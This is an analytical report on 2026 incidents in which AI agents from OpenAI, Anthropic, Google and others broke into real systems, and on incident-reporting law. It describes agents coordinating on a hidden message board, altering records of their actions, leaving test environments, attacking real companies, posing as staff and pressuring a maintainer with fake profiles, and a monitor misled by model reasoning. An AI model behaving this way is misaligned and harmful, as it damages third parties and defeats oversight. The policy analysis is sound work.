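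Denar.mk's *Повеќе од 1.200 AI агенти создадоа тајна соба за разговор*, a Macedonian retelling of a magazine article, reports that 1,206 agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages in a week. About 700 took part in the operation against Hugging Face, and the agents later tried to alter records of what they had done. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and gained full control of one. OpenAI maintained that the break-in had not affected customer data or services.

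Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. It told law enforcement and announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems three days later, linked it to the attack and came forward on 21 July.

OpenAI could have acted much earlier. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports, based on the company's technical report, that the behaviour behind the break-in had emerged in OpenAI's research environment in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. Some employees apparently knew about the agents' message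 board and did not alert the executives who handled security. The computers had recorded all of the problem and people had noticed part of it, but no one who knew treated it as a reason to stop the tests.

OpenAI asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour, and all three published reports on 26 August. Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company still had not disclosed everything. David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist who once led a team at Anthropic, complained in the Denar.mk article that the outside investigators had only limited access to OpenAI's systems.

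### How the other cases came to light

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began searching the records of its own hacking tests. It reviewed 141,006 runs and within a day had found three cases, described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In each, the model had to find a hidden piece of information in a fictional company's network. The contractor Irregular had built the tests, and because of a misunderstanding the machines were connected to the internet, although the instructions stated that they were not.

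Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, copied credentials and accessed several hundred rows of customer or business data. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious code in a public software library, and 15 real systems, including one at a security company, installed it within about an hour. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets, broke into one company's application and stopped when it concluded that the company was real. Anthropic initially reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

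The first search missed a fourth case, from January, because the AI agent Anthropic used to look through the records overlooked some of them. In September Anthropic reported a much wider search of about 481 million transcripts, which found nothing else as serious. Anthropic had the evidence all along, but it normally ran automated reviews on only a sample of such records, so it could miss a break-in even with a complete log.

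Meta disclosed its incident on 5 August. Irregular had run that test too, and told the Associated Press that the cause was the problem Anthropic had described a week earlier. Irregular also ran the tests in which Gemini broke into three companies in May, but Google confirmed those break-ins only in September, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about them. Developers that share a contractor have good reason to exchange reports quickly, since a fault in one company's test may also be in another's.

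Epoch AI, the research organisation that publishes a set of hard mathematics problems called FrontierMath, did notice the agents on its website. Trajectory Labs, an AI safety company, had asked about 40 agents for the official answers to nonexistent FrontierMath problems and told them never to stop. According to TecnoAndroid's *Gemini*, Epoch's staff saw the traffic and set up a channel for the agents to write to them. In three hours the staff received 487 messages, some from agents posing as Epoch employees, and more than 36,000 requests to a decoy. Trajectory Labs found out by reading its transcripts and told Epoch the next morning.

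The two organisations moved the tests to a copy of the website, but some agents returned to the real one. Epoch later agreed to take part in further tests on its live site. GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?* reports that Trajectory Labs suspended all its safety tests on 2 November. *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that the company has admitted it should have asked Epoch's permission before the tests. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch has not verified this.

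### How long disclosure took

Manifold Security, an AI agent security company, has listed 59 publicly reported incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 in which agents took harmful actions that their operators did not intend. The median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*. Only 24 per cent of the disclosures fully explained the root cause, and 12 per cent gave the exact model and version.

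Manifold has a commercial interest in the subject, but the larger problem is that its figure leaves out undisclosed incidents. Some of these will become public after a long delay, and others never will, so the true median is probably longer than 70 days.

The delays in the table are broadly similar. The Education Department case became public after 100 days, the Medicare case after 98 and the false police tip after 83. These totals include both the time the developer took to notice the event and the time it then took to tell anyone. Anthropic took 72 days to discover the police tip and nine more to inform the police. The police department called the delay "unacceptable", according to AFP's *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Faster notification would have shortened that delay only slightly, because nearly all the time had passed before anyone at Anthropic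 knew.

OpenAI was slower to report the break-in at the Medicare portal. It identified the break-in in August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, in an email to a public mailbox. The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency* reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, conceded that the company "should have been a lot faster". He said that staff were working through 50 petabytes of records, and that some governments want a warning at once while others want a thorough analysis first.

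Disclosing quickly can reduce accuracy. Anthropic notified the three organisations three days after it found its July cases and published an account three days after that. By September it had withdrawn the account's main conclusion, and it blamed the error partly on its wish to disclose quickly. Still, an early report that later needs correcting is more useful to a victim than no report, because the victim can change its passwords without knowing why the model attacked.

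Developers have begun to report precursors as well as break-ins. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, although the agent never ran them. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that this had happened only a few weeks earlier. OpenAI suspected that the cause was training meant to protect models from malicious instructions, but was not sure.

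### Security lapses or misbehaving models

Many critics of the industry think these were ordinary security failures. A contractor left test machines connected to the internet, and the companies did not watch their logs. Irregular ran the tests in the Anthropic, Meta and Google cases, and those tests required hacking. Fortune (2026) reports that Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped write the company's account of the attack, concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasises the missed signs and the gaps in OpenAI's monitoring. If this reading is right, the remedy is well known. Developers should seal their test environments, check that they are sealed and monitor them.

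In July, Anthropic similarly called its three cases closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (whether a model acts as its makers intend). The company had relied on the reasoning the models wrote as they worked, which repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. In September, it decided that it should not have taken those statements at face value.

The researchers had restarted the Mythos 5 run from different points and changed the evidence the model saw. Stronger signs that the systems were real made it more likely to mention possible harm but barely changed its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. They also showed the same evidence piece by piece to fresh copies of the model, without the history of the task, and these copies were much more likely to judge the systems real. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence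 in a way that favoured finishing the task.

The restarts also weakened a hopeful finding from July, when Anthropic had stressed that its newest model, the internal research model, stopped when it recognised a real target. In most of the later restarts it carried on, so the original outcome may have been luck. The evidence on Opus 4.7 supports the security reading better. That model knew the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise, and it attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised. Clearer instructions would probably have prevented some of the damage.

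Anthropic was investigating its own products, and has given METR access to carry out an independent review. But there is other evidence that a setup error was not the whole problem. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had given its agents internet access on purpose. In the worst run, an agent based on Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a software project and created fake profiles to pressure the person in charge of it, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress. Anthropic answered that the institute had tested the model under "deliberately permissive conditions", without its usual safeguards or specific limits on internet use, according to CNN (2026). Those conditions do limit what the test shows about how often such behaviour would occur in a product. But in October Anthropic's own review found that the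 model was very hard to turn away from the attack, even after the researchers told it that it was dealing with real people.

The model submitted the visa applications without a break-in. It was supposed to complete a practice form, but when that form failed to load, it found the real one on the State Department's website and submitted that instead (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). Anthropic calls this "persistence", meaning that a model works around an obstacle when it should stop. The police tip is a weaker example because Anthropic had told the model to invent tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out (Anderson, 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip*). The Epoch agents are weaker evidence still, because Trajectory Labs had given them an impossible task and forbidden them to give up.

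An experiment by Anthropic suggests that this kind of persistence might come from flawed training. Developers train models partly by reward, and a badly designed exercise can reward cheating. After researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 such exercises, it broke out of its test environment and attacked outside systems in simulations. The same model had behaved less badly before this training. The experiment shows that flawed training can produce such behaviour, but not that it caused the 2026 incidents, for which Anthropic found no single root cause.

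OpenAI concluded that the Hugging Face break-in was as much a failure of alignment as of security, and this seems the better description of the year's incidents as a whole. Anthropic is probably right that its four break-ins would not have happened in sealed environments. But agents that people use to book travel or search the web can't be sealed off, because they need the internet. For them, protection depends on the model's own behaviour and on filters that block harmful actions. Anthropic reports that the filters on one of its public models would have stopped the three main incidents. It also found that one of its new monitoring systems would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real.

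Some claims have exaggerated AI's role. In November the US Homeland Security Secretary, Markwayne Mullin, passed on a suggestion that superintelligence might be behind outages at Microsoft, the FAA and other organisations. Investigators traced the outages to causes such as a router installation and a software bug, and found no evidence of malicious AI. Others suspect that companies disclose incidents for publicity. In *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*, Constellation Research asked whether the disclosure was "real worry or marketing". A company might benefit from a reputation for powerful models, but that does little to explain the cases made public by Reuters, *The Wall Street Journal* or the Australian prime minister.

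### Pauses, thresholds and a shelved release

Anthropic had acted on milder signs earlier in the year. In February it discarded three days of training on one model because the model was learning to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training exercises for about a month and flagged more than 10 per cent of the exercises as faulty. It also moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. These were real sacrifices, and no accident had forced the company to make them. But Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that the effort missed the tests that outside contractors ran. Staff had also wrongly dismissed some flags on faulty exercises as false positives.

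Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, when it saw that models might have reached the internet. It identified the break-ins the next day. It also paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks. By the end of August it had resumed most of this work, with a system that blocks attempts to leave a test environment and alerts a person. These measures focused on hacking tests and higher-risk training. Some of the visa applications date from August, after Anthropic had announced the first break-ins, so the response had not covered the kind of test that produced them. In October, according to AFP, the company turned off internet access in internal testing until it could confirm that its monitoring worked, but NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* describes a restriction on only some types of access.

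OpenAI isolated the research model at the centre of the Hugging Face attack and held back its largest planned training run, according to a second letter from the Office of Rep. Casar. In the letter, the office asked whether Anthropic would do the same. OpenAI restarted the run on 28 August. In late September, after an agent in training got around network restrictions, it paused training and other tool-using work on its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. On 28 September it shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers were worried about unauthorised behaviour. This is the clearest case of a developer giving up something valuable because of a warning, but the company can reverse the decision whenever it chooses, which it could not do with a regulator's grounding order.

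The two companies had also written down in advance what they would do as models became more capable. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets "High" and "Critical" levels for dangerous abilities such as hacking. In the 2025 version, a model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development too. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach Critical for hacking. Two days later it began releasing the model, but with its strongest hacking abilities restricted.

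Such thresholds were also a poor match for the 2026 incidents, because they measure what a model can do when asked, and the incidents came from what models did without instructions. The attack on Hugging Face happened before OpenAI had rated any model Critical, and Claude Haiku 4.5, which sent the police tip, belongs to Anthropic's smallest line of models.

Anthropic had weakened its commitment to pause five months before the July disclosures. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had promised since 2023 that the company would pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Under a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, Semafor reported that month. The argument for the change is that a careful developer that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful one. But a developer rarely has a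 significant lead in a close race, which is also when it is most tempted to cut corners. Anthropic's pauses that summer were therefore voluntary and did not test the commitment. At the end of August the company called for a verifiable way for the whole industry to slow down together, which would remove the competitive objection to pausing if other developers agreed to it.

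## Rules for reporting AI incidents and near misses

When the incidents of 2026 happened, few laws specified what AI developers had to disclose or when. According to Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), as of July 2025 only China and the European Union required companies to report incidents involving general-purpose AI. California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's will follow in January 2027, according to Tam's *United States*, a law firm's overview. Members of Congress from both parties have proposed national rules, but none has become law. In October 2026 the White House told developers that reporting was compulsory anyway, without naming a penalty.

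### The laws compared

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Three of the four kinds of incident involve serious harm: death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), death or injury after a developer loses control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single event. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get round their controls, even if no harm results, when this happens outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour and shows that a catastrophe has become materially more likely.

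New York's RAISE Act uses much the same list but gives developers 72 hours to report instead of 15 days. The state is also setting up an office called DIGIT to monitor incidents and enforce the law, as Matias and Zhang (2026) explain in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*.

In the EU, the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI signed in 2025, sets fixed deadlines for these reports. It also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, which the Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention.

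Australia has not decided to make reporting of AI incidents mandatory. Its government accepted all 18 recommendations of an urgent review that followed the break-in at the Medicare portal. One was to consider mandatory reporting, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, which relays a report in *The Guardian*. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, also promised a new AI safety regulator.

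| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act and code) | Australia (under consideration) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | No |
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Developers of models on a similar scale | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | AI companies |
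| What triggers a report | Death or injury from tampering or loss of control, catastrophic harm, or dangerous deception of the developer | Much the same list | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of fundamental rights and, under the code, serious cybersecurity breaches | Possibly misbehaving models and cyber incidents involving agents |
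| Deadline | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | Not set |
| Near misses | Only under the deception clause | As in California | Not on their own | Not settled |
| Internal testing | Yes, if it causes one of the listed events | As in California | Yes, if it causes one of the listed events | Not settled |
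| Who investigates | The developer | The developer, with DIGIT monitoring | The developer, though the EU's AI Office can demand information | Not settled |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, for large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Not settled, but may include a criminal offence |

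The penalties differ more than the deadlines do. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum fine is $600 million in the EU and $1 million in California. The Australian review suggested that the government consider going further than either, by making it a crime to develop a model that carries out harmful actions if the developer failed to take reasonable steps to prevent them.

### The Hugging Face breach as a test

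In September 2026 the think tank GovAI published a policy brief on these laws, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. It notes that California officials said the July break-in at Hugging Face did not meet the state's reporting threshold, and that OpenAI notified the EU authorities.

California's answer largely follows from its list of triggers. The breach injured nobody, and no known loss came close to $1 billion. The deception clause is a closer fit, because the agents used unauthorised channels and later tried to alter the records of what they had done. The exception for tests did not necessarily apply, since OpenAI was testing the agents' ability to hack, not their willingness to deceive. But officials would still have had to find that the agents' behaviour made a catastrophe materially more likely, and the law gives no scale for measuring that, so another official could reasonably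 have decided differently.

OpenAI notified the EU, but the law may not have required it to. The code covers a break-in at another company's servers much more clearly than the Act does, and the European Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models until 2 August, three weeks after the breach.

The deadlines would have made no difference, because OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents on 19 July and announced it on 21 July, before any of them would have passed. New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 22 July, the code's five-day deadline for a cybersecurity breach on 24 July and California's 15-day deadline on 3 August. An earlier warning could only have come from the weeks before the break-in, when agents were already exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. None of these rules clearly requires a developer to report such behaviour while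 it remains harmless.

These deadlines start when a company discovers an incident, so they do nothing about slow discovery. Anthropic took 81 days to tell the police about the false tip, and a 72-hour rule would have cut only six days from that delay. The rule would have helped more with the Medicare portal, because OpenAI took weeks to report that break-in after finding it. But OpenAI would have had to report the break-in only if it was serious enough, and it might not have been, since the agent had seen no personal data.

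### The White House demand and the federal guidance

On 8 October 2026 Anthropic told the State Department that one of its models had filed visa applications. The next day the Super Intelligence Force, a task force President Trump had set up to deal with AI risks, declared that AI companies must disclose security incidents involving their models and repair the damage. It called this a national security obligation, not a voluntary step, but specified no penalty or means of enforcement, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026).

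The task force then warned companies that it would not tolerate late notification. But it discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting, on 15 October, as Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. At that meeting, it assigned Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to build a reporting system. The task force has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI.

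Without a new law, the demand depends on what agencies can do under existing laws. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, described the administration as embracing legal liability to enforce AI safety. A company that wanted to comply would still have had to guess which events to report.

A partial answer came on 16 October, when the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). Its ten practices are voluntary and cover the training and evaluation of AI agents, which the document calls "super intelligence" agents.

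The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the limits its operator set on the task, or the operator's ability to oversee it. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. An action does not count as uninstructed if an attacker tricked the agent into it. A control near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so".

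This threshold is much lower than California's because it depends on what the agent did, not on how much harm followed. The Hugging Face break-in is plainly a control incident, and so are the visa applications, although they did no harm. The scripts that an OpenAI agent wrote to copy outgoing email, but never ran, look like a near miss. The police tip is harder to classify, because sending one was arguably among the tasks that Anthropic had told the model to invent. The agencies left severity scores for future work, so "significant" has no fixed meaning yet.

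The law firm Epstein Becker Green summarised the reporting practices in the National Law Review. A developer should tell everyone whose systems its agent compromised, including those whose systems it used only to reach its real target, and share timelines and transcripts with them. It should then meet any legal duty to report. After that, the agencies invite it to send NIST and the NSA information on control incidents and near misses, with an explanation of what the agent did without permission.

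NIST sets standards and, like NASA, does not issue fines. Pilots who report to NASA can escape a fine, but developers that follow NIST's guidance have no comparable assurance. The law firm expects the voluntary practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably. If it is right, a developer that ignores them may fare worse in court.

### Who the liability relief would protect

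On 12 November the task force met again and recommended that federal agencies be more lenient with companies after cyberattacks. Journalists disagreed about whether it meant AI developers or the companies that were attacked. If it meant developers, the relief is an early form of safe harbour for reporting what their own models do. Otherwise, developers still face the October demand with no protection.

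News reports differ on which companies the White House wants to give liability relief. Eastland's *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (2026) reports that an unnamed official told her agencies should limit regulatory liability for the next 12 months, and possibly longer, to encourage AI companies to report critical incidents. LeMagIT's *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix* (2026) similarly describes relief for AI companies whose models carry out attacks. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* instead says the relief is for companies whose defences AI had overwhelmed.

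The administration's statement supports Geller. According to CNA's account of it, the task force discussed how to encourage providers of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, to come forward about weaknesses and attacks "without fear of legal consequences". The statement mentioned AI developers separately, in connection with national standards for reporting safety incidents, and CNA's account includes no promise of legal relief for them. Geller also quotes a passage about organisations that "only a short time ago had reasonable protections in place", which describes victims of an attack much better than the developer of the attacking model.

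The two versions overlap a little, because an AI company can also be the victim of an attack, as Hugging Face was. Eastland's source may also have been describing plans that the public statement left out. But the only evidence for relief that covers developers' own models comes from one anonymous official, so the task force more likely proposed to protect companies that suffer attacks.

That would still be useful because a victim that notices a break-in, as Hugging Face did, can warn the government before the developer knows about it, although not every victim will notice. But relief from regulators would not stop customers from suing, and the meeting produced only a recommendation. A 2015 law that protects companies when they monitor their networks for threats and share information about them was also due to expire in December.

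### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI concluded that the laws in California, New York and the EU do not reliably ensure that incidents are reported, independently investigated or used to improve safety. Its brief makes seven recommendations, and events in 2026 illustrate the need for each.

| Recommendation | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Extend mandatory reporting to near misses | OpenAI's agents were leaving their test environments weeks before the Hugging Face break-in |
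| Include training, evaluation and internal use | Most of the known break-ins happened during tests |
| Require independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses | OpenAI invited its own outside investigators |
| Require more reliable ways to tell whose agent acted | Transluce, a research lab, could not say for certain whose agents had tried to hack the Canadian archives |
| Specify what data developers must preserve | Agents tried to alter the records of the Hugging Face attack |
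| Pilot safe harbours for early, candid reports | OpenAI told the Australian government about the Medicare break-in weeks after finding it |
| Require plans to fix faults, follow them up and share the lessons | Models from three developers broke into companies during tests run by the same contractor |

Reporting near misses would probably help most, because the laws already cover some of the worst outcomes but miss most of what comes before them. Independent investigation also matters, because companies may not correct their own mistaken explanations. Anthropic publicly withdrew its first explanation of its July break-ins after two months, but a company less willing to correct itself could leave the wrong explanation standing, and other developers would then fix the wrong thing.

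California may go further. On 18 November it published recommendations for AI safety legislation, including safety standards and continuing oversight of developers (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*).

### What other industries do

Wei and Heim compared incident reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They classified each system by its goal, who sends and receives reports, what type of incident it covers, how close to harm an event must come to qualify, whether reporting is compulsory, who learns the reporter's identity and what happens after a report.

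The goal of a reporting system affects most of the other choices. A system can be used to learn from mistakes or to hold companies responsible for them, and Wei and Heim found that few systems do both, because the prospect of a fine discourages voluntary reports. They suggest that policymakers who want both may need separate systems. The American government asked for both in October, when the task force threatened companies that report late and, within days, NIST invited companies to report near misses voluntarily. The two requests would fit together better if the government promised that a voluntary report would not lead to punishment.

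The comparison also shows why relying on one group of reporters is risky. One study estimated that 91 per cent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft were reported to the American aviation regulator. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten other sources contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7 per cent of all reports and added information to another 7 per cent that someone else had also filed. The pesticide industry collects reports from an even wider range of sources, including farm workers, doctors, hospitals and poison control centres.

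Outsiders, including journalists, a research lab and Hugging Face, found many of the AI incidents of 2026. California's system accepts reports from the public but requires them only from frontier developers. That requirement doesn't cover Irregular, the contractor whose tests led to break-ins by other companies' models, or Trajectory Labs, whose test agents bombarded Epoch AI's website.

Matias and Zhang raise a related problem with open models. Anyone can download and run them, and the developer cannot see what happens afterwards. In June 2026 researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models could power a worm that changes its strategy as it spreads between devices. Matias and Zhang want reporting to cover the whole chain of companies that supply and deploy a model. They also object to basing the duty to report on the computing power used in training, because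 an agent's danger depends on how much freedom it has and what tools it can use.

Wei and Heim finished their study in 2025, before the year's break-ins, so they had little evidence of how AI developers respond to reporting rules. They also chose industries with long-established reporting systems, which are a good source of designs but don't show how often new systems fail before gaining people's trust.

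### Reports as evidence in lawsuits

A company's incident report may record what broke, when the company found out and which safeguards were too weak. These details can help other companies avoid a similar failure, but Hoefer points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor would also value them in a case against the company.

Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms from AI, thinks legal liability is the main reason companies have not shared their incident records. McGregor (2026) explains in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that a person who sues for damages has to show a harm, and a company's list of incidents is a list of harms that a court may order it to hand over. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction, with about two thousand similar suits pending. Companies do keep complaints and bug reports,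 but they avoid calling them incidents.

The law firm Epstein Becker Green suggested that companies run incident investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate, noting that the federal guidance doesn't mention legal privilege, which can keep communications with a lawyer out of court. McGregor similarly recommends that in-house lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements. These practices may make a company's own products safer, but other companies don't learn from its incidents.

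The objection is strongest against voluntary reporting, because a company can stay silent. A compulsory rule removes that choice, but the company can still write a report that meets the legal requirements and explains very little. In 2024, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposed a safe harbour so that taking part in a reporting system would not expose developers to legal liability. For voluntary schemes, it suggested a kind of bond that developers pay in advance and get back in stages if they take part in good faith.

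A safe harbour may make it harder for people harmed by an AI system to prove what the company knew. How much harder depends largely on whether it protects the report or the company. If it covers only the report, a victim can still sue and demand the original logs. Aviation's safe harbour instead protects people from penalties for honest mistakes, but not for accidents or crimes. A similar AI rule could cover OpenAI's signs of trouble in May and June but not the break-in itself. Protection would then be strongest for near misses, where the public has the most to learn and nobody has yet suffered a loss.

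### Trivial reports

A rule that covers near misses could bury the agency that receives them. Some rough figures suggest how large the problem would be. When Anthropic first searched its hacking tests in July, it reviewed 141,006 runs. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, agents took unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. If Anthropic's runs had gone wrong at the same rate, they would have produced about 11,600 reports:

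141,006 × 10/122 ≈ 11,600

NASA's aviation reporting system received 8,846 reports in February 2026, so this would be about five weeks' work for an organisation of that size. The estimate is probably too high, because the British tests were deliberately permissive and because one faulty test can produce hundreds of identical events that fit into a single report. But it covers only one developer and one kind of test. In September Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts, and a duty to report every small slip in them would be unworkable.

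The NRC handles a similar problem by screening its reports. It set aside most of those for 2024 before any detailed analysis. AI regulators could also set different deadlines, requiring immediate notice of a break-in and a monthly summary of blocked attempts. But they would need a way to recognise the reports that matter, and they have nothing like the NRC's models of each plant.

Underreporting may be the more immediate problem. Matias and Zhang argue that the RAISE Act gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting, and they want the state to make reporting less burdensome and set strong conflict-of-interest standards.

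### What counts as an incident

Wei and Heim found no agreed definition of an AI incident in July 2025, and a year later the American and European laws still defined it differently. In June 2026 members of Congress introduced H.R. 9333. McGregor describes the bill as an attempt to define the whole range of terms, from vulnerabilities to catastrophes, and to prepare for federal reporting. He expects political agreement on the terms and thresholds to be difficult.

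Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes a way to define incidents without listing them. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a "national security case", an evidence-backed argument that the model poses no unacceptable threat. Any event that weakened a claim in that argument would count as an incident, and the developer would have to report it to a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it. Suppose a developer claims that its model can't help an ordinary programmer find security flaws. If such a programmer then used the model to find one, the developer would have to report it, even if the programmer never exploited the flaw.

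This definition would cover near misses and would change as models and safeguards changed. But developers would write their own cases, and few events would count as incidents under a vague one. An agency would therefore have to check the cases before relying on them. Ortega's scheme also applies only to models released to the public. It would have missed the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during OpenAI's internal testing, although he notes that developers could write such cases for internal use too.

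Agreed terms would not make every report accurate. Matias and Zhang warn that some training methods give models a reason to mislead testers and incident investigators, and that scientists have no reliable way to reduce the problem. Anthropic had a similar problem when it relied on its models' written reasoning to explain the July break-ins.

McGregor wants governments to start with AI security incidents and label them clearly as such, because channels for reporting security problems already exist and companies object to them less. This would cover most of the break-ins of 2026. It might leave out the visa applications and the police tip, because the models used public forms as any visitor could.

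## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The cases differ most in what happened between the first signal of a hazard and the time when nearly everybody agreed it existed. During that time, officials kept thalidomide off the American market and biologists paused their experiments, but in other cases hundreds of people died. The table lists the cases in order of first signal and adds the space shuttle Challenger. The last column counts the harm done before the hazard was widely recognized, except for thalidomide, where it gives the total.

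| Case | First signal | Who received it | First action | Wide recognition | Harm in between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide | Reports of nerve damage, by 1959 | The manufacturer and the British distributor; the FDA from early 1961 | British warning label, August 1960; FDA questions, February 1961 | Late 1961 | Over 10,000 children, 17 of them American |
| DC-10 cargo door | Door burst and floor collapsed in a ground test, 1970 | McDonnell Douglas; the FAA from June 1972 | Voluntary service bulletins, 1972 | March 1974 | 346 deaths |
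| Recombinant DNA | Pollack's objection to the SV40 experiment, 1971 | Berg | Berg put off the experiment, 1971; wider pause, July 1974 | Never, as the hazard did not appear | None documented |
| CFCs | Molina and Rowland's calculation, June 1974 | Governments and producers | Oregon's ban on CFC sprays, June 1975 | 1985 to 1987 | About a third of the spring ozone over Halley |
| Approach to Dulles | A United crew descended too soon, autumn 1974 | United and the FAA's tower at Dulles | United's notice to its own crews | December 1974 | 92 deaths |
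| Challenger | Weak seals in the booster rockets, 1977 | NASA managers | Work on a new joint in 1985, while flights continued | January 1986 | 7 deaths |
| Three Mile Island | Valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, September 1977 | Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC | A misleading indicator light, 1978; no new instructions | March 1979 | Half a reactor core melted |
| Davis-Besse reactor lid | Boric acid deposits and corrosion, by 1998 | The plant's staff | Inspection, February 2002 | 2002 | A hole through all but the lid's thin liner |
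| 737 MAX | Slow reaction in a simulator, 2012 | Boeing; the FAA after the first crash | Emergency directive, November 2018 | March 2019 | 346 deaths |
| Reagan National | Near collision, May 2013 | Tower controllers and the FAA | Part of the helicopter route removed, March 2025 | January 2025 | 67 deaths |
| OpenAI's agents | Agents leaving their test environments, from May 2026 | Some OpenAI employees | Model isolated, July 2026 | Experts still disagree about the cause | Break-in at Hugging Face |

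### Five differences between the cases

The same evidence had different effects depending on whether a product was already on sale. Reports of nerve damage helped to keep thalidomide off the American market, but led to a warning on the label in Britain and West Germany, where the drug was already on sale. This is the closest comparison in the table to a controlled experiment, although the countries also had different laws. An early warning helps only if the approving body hears of it, and Boeing apparently never told the FAA about its test pilot's slow reaction.

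Approval also shifts the burden of proof, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. Merrell had to show that thalidomide was safe, but once the DC-10 and the MAX were flying, the FAA had to find them unsafe before it could restrict them. CFCs offer a partial test because they had never needed approval, yet their makers still argued that regulators should wait for proof of harm. American agencies restricted spray cans based on a calculation, while most European governments waited. So the burden of proof depended partly on what evidence officials chose to require.

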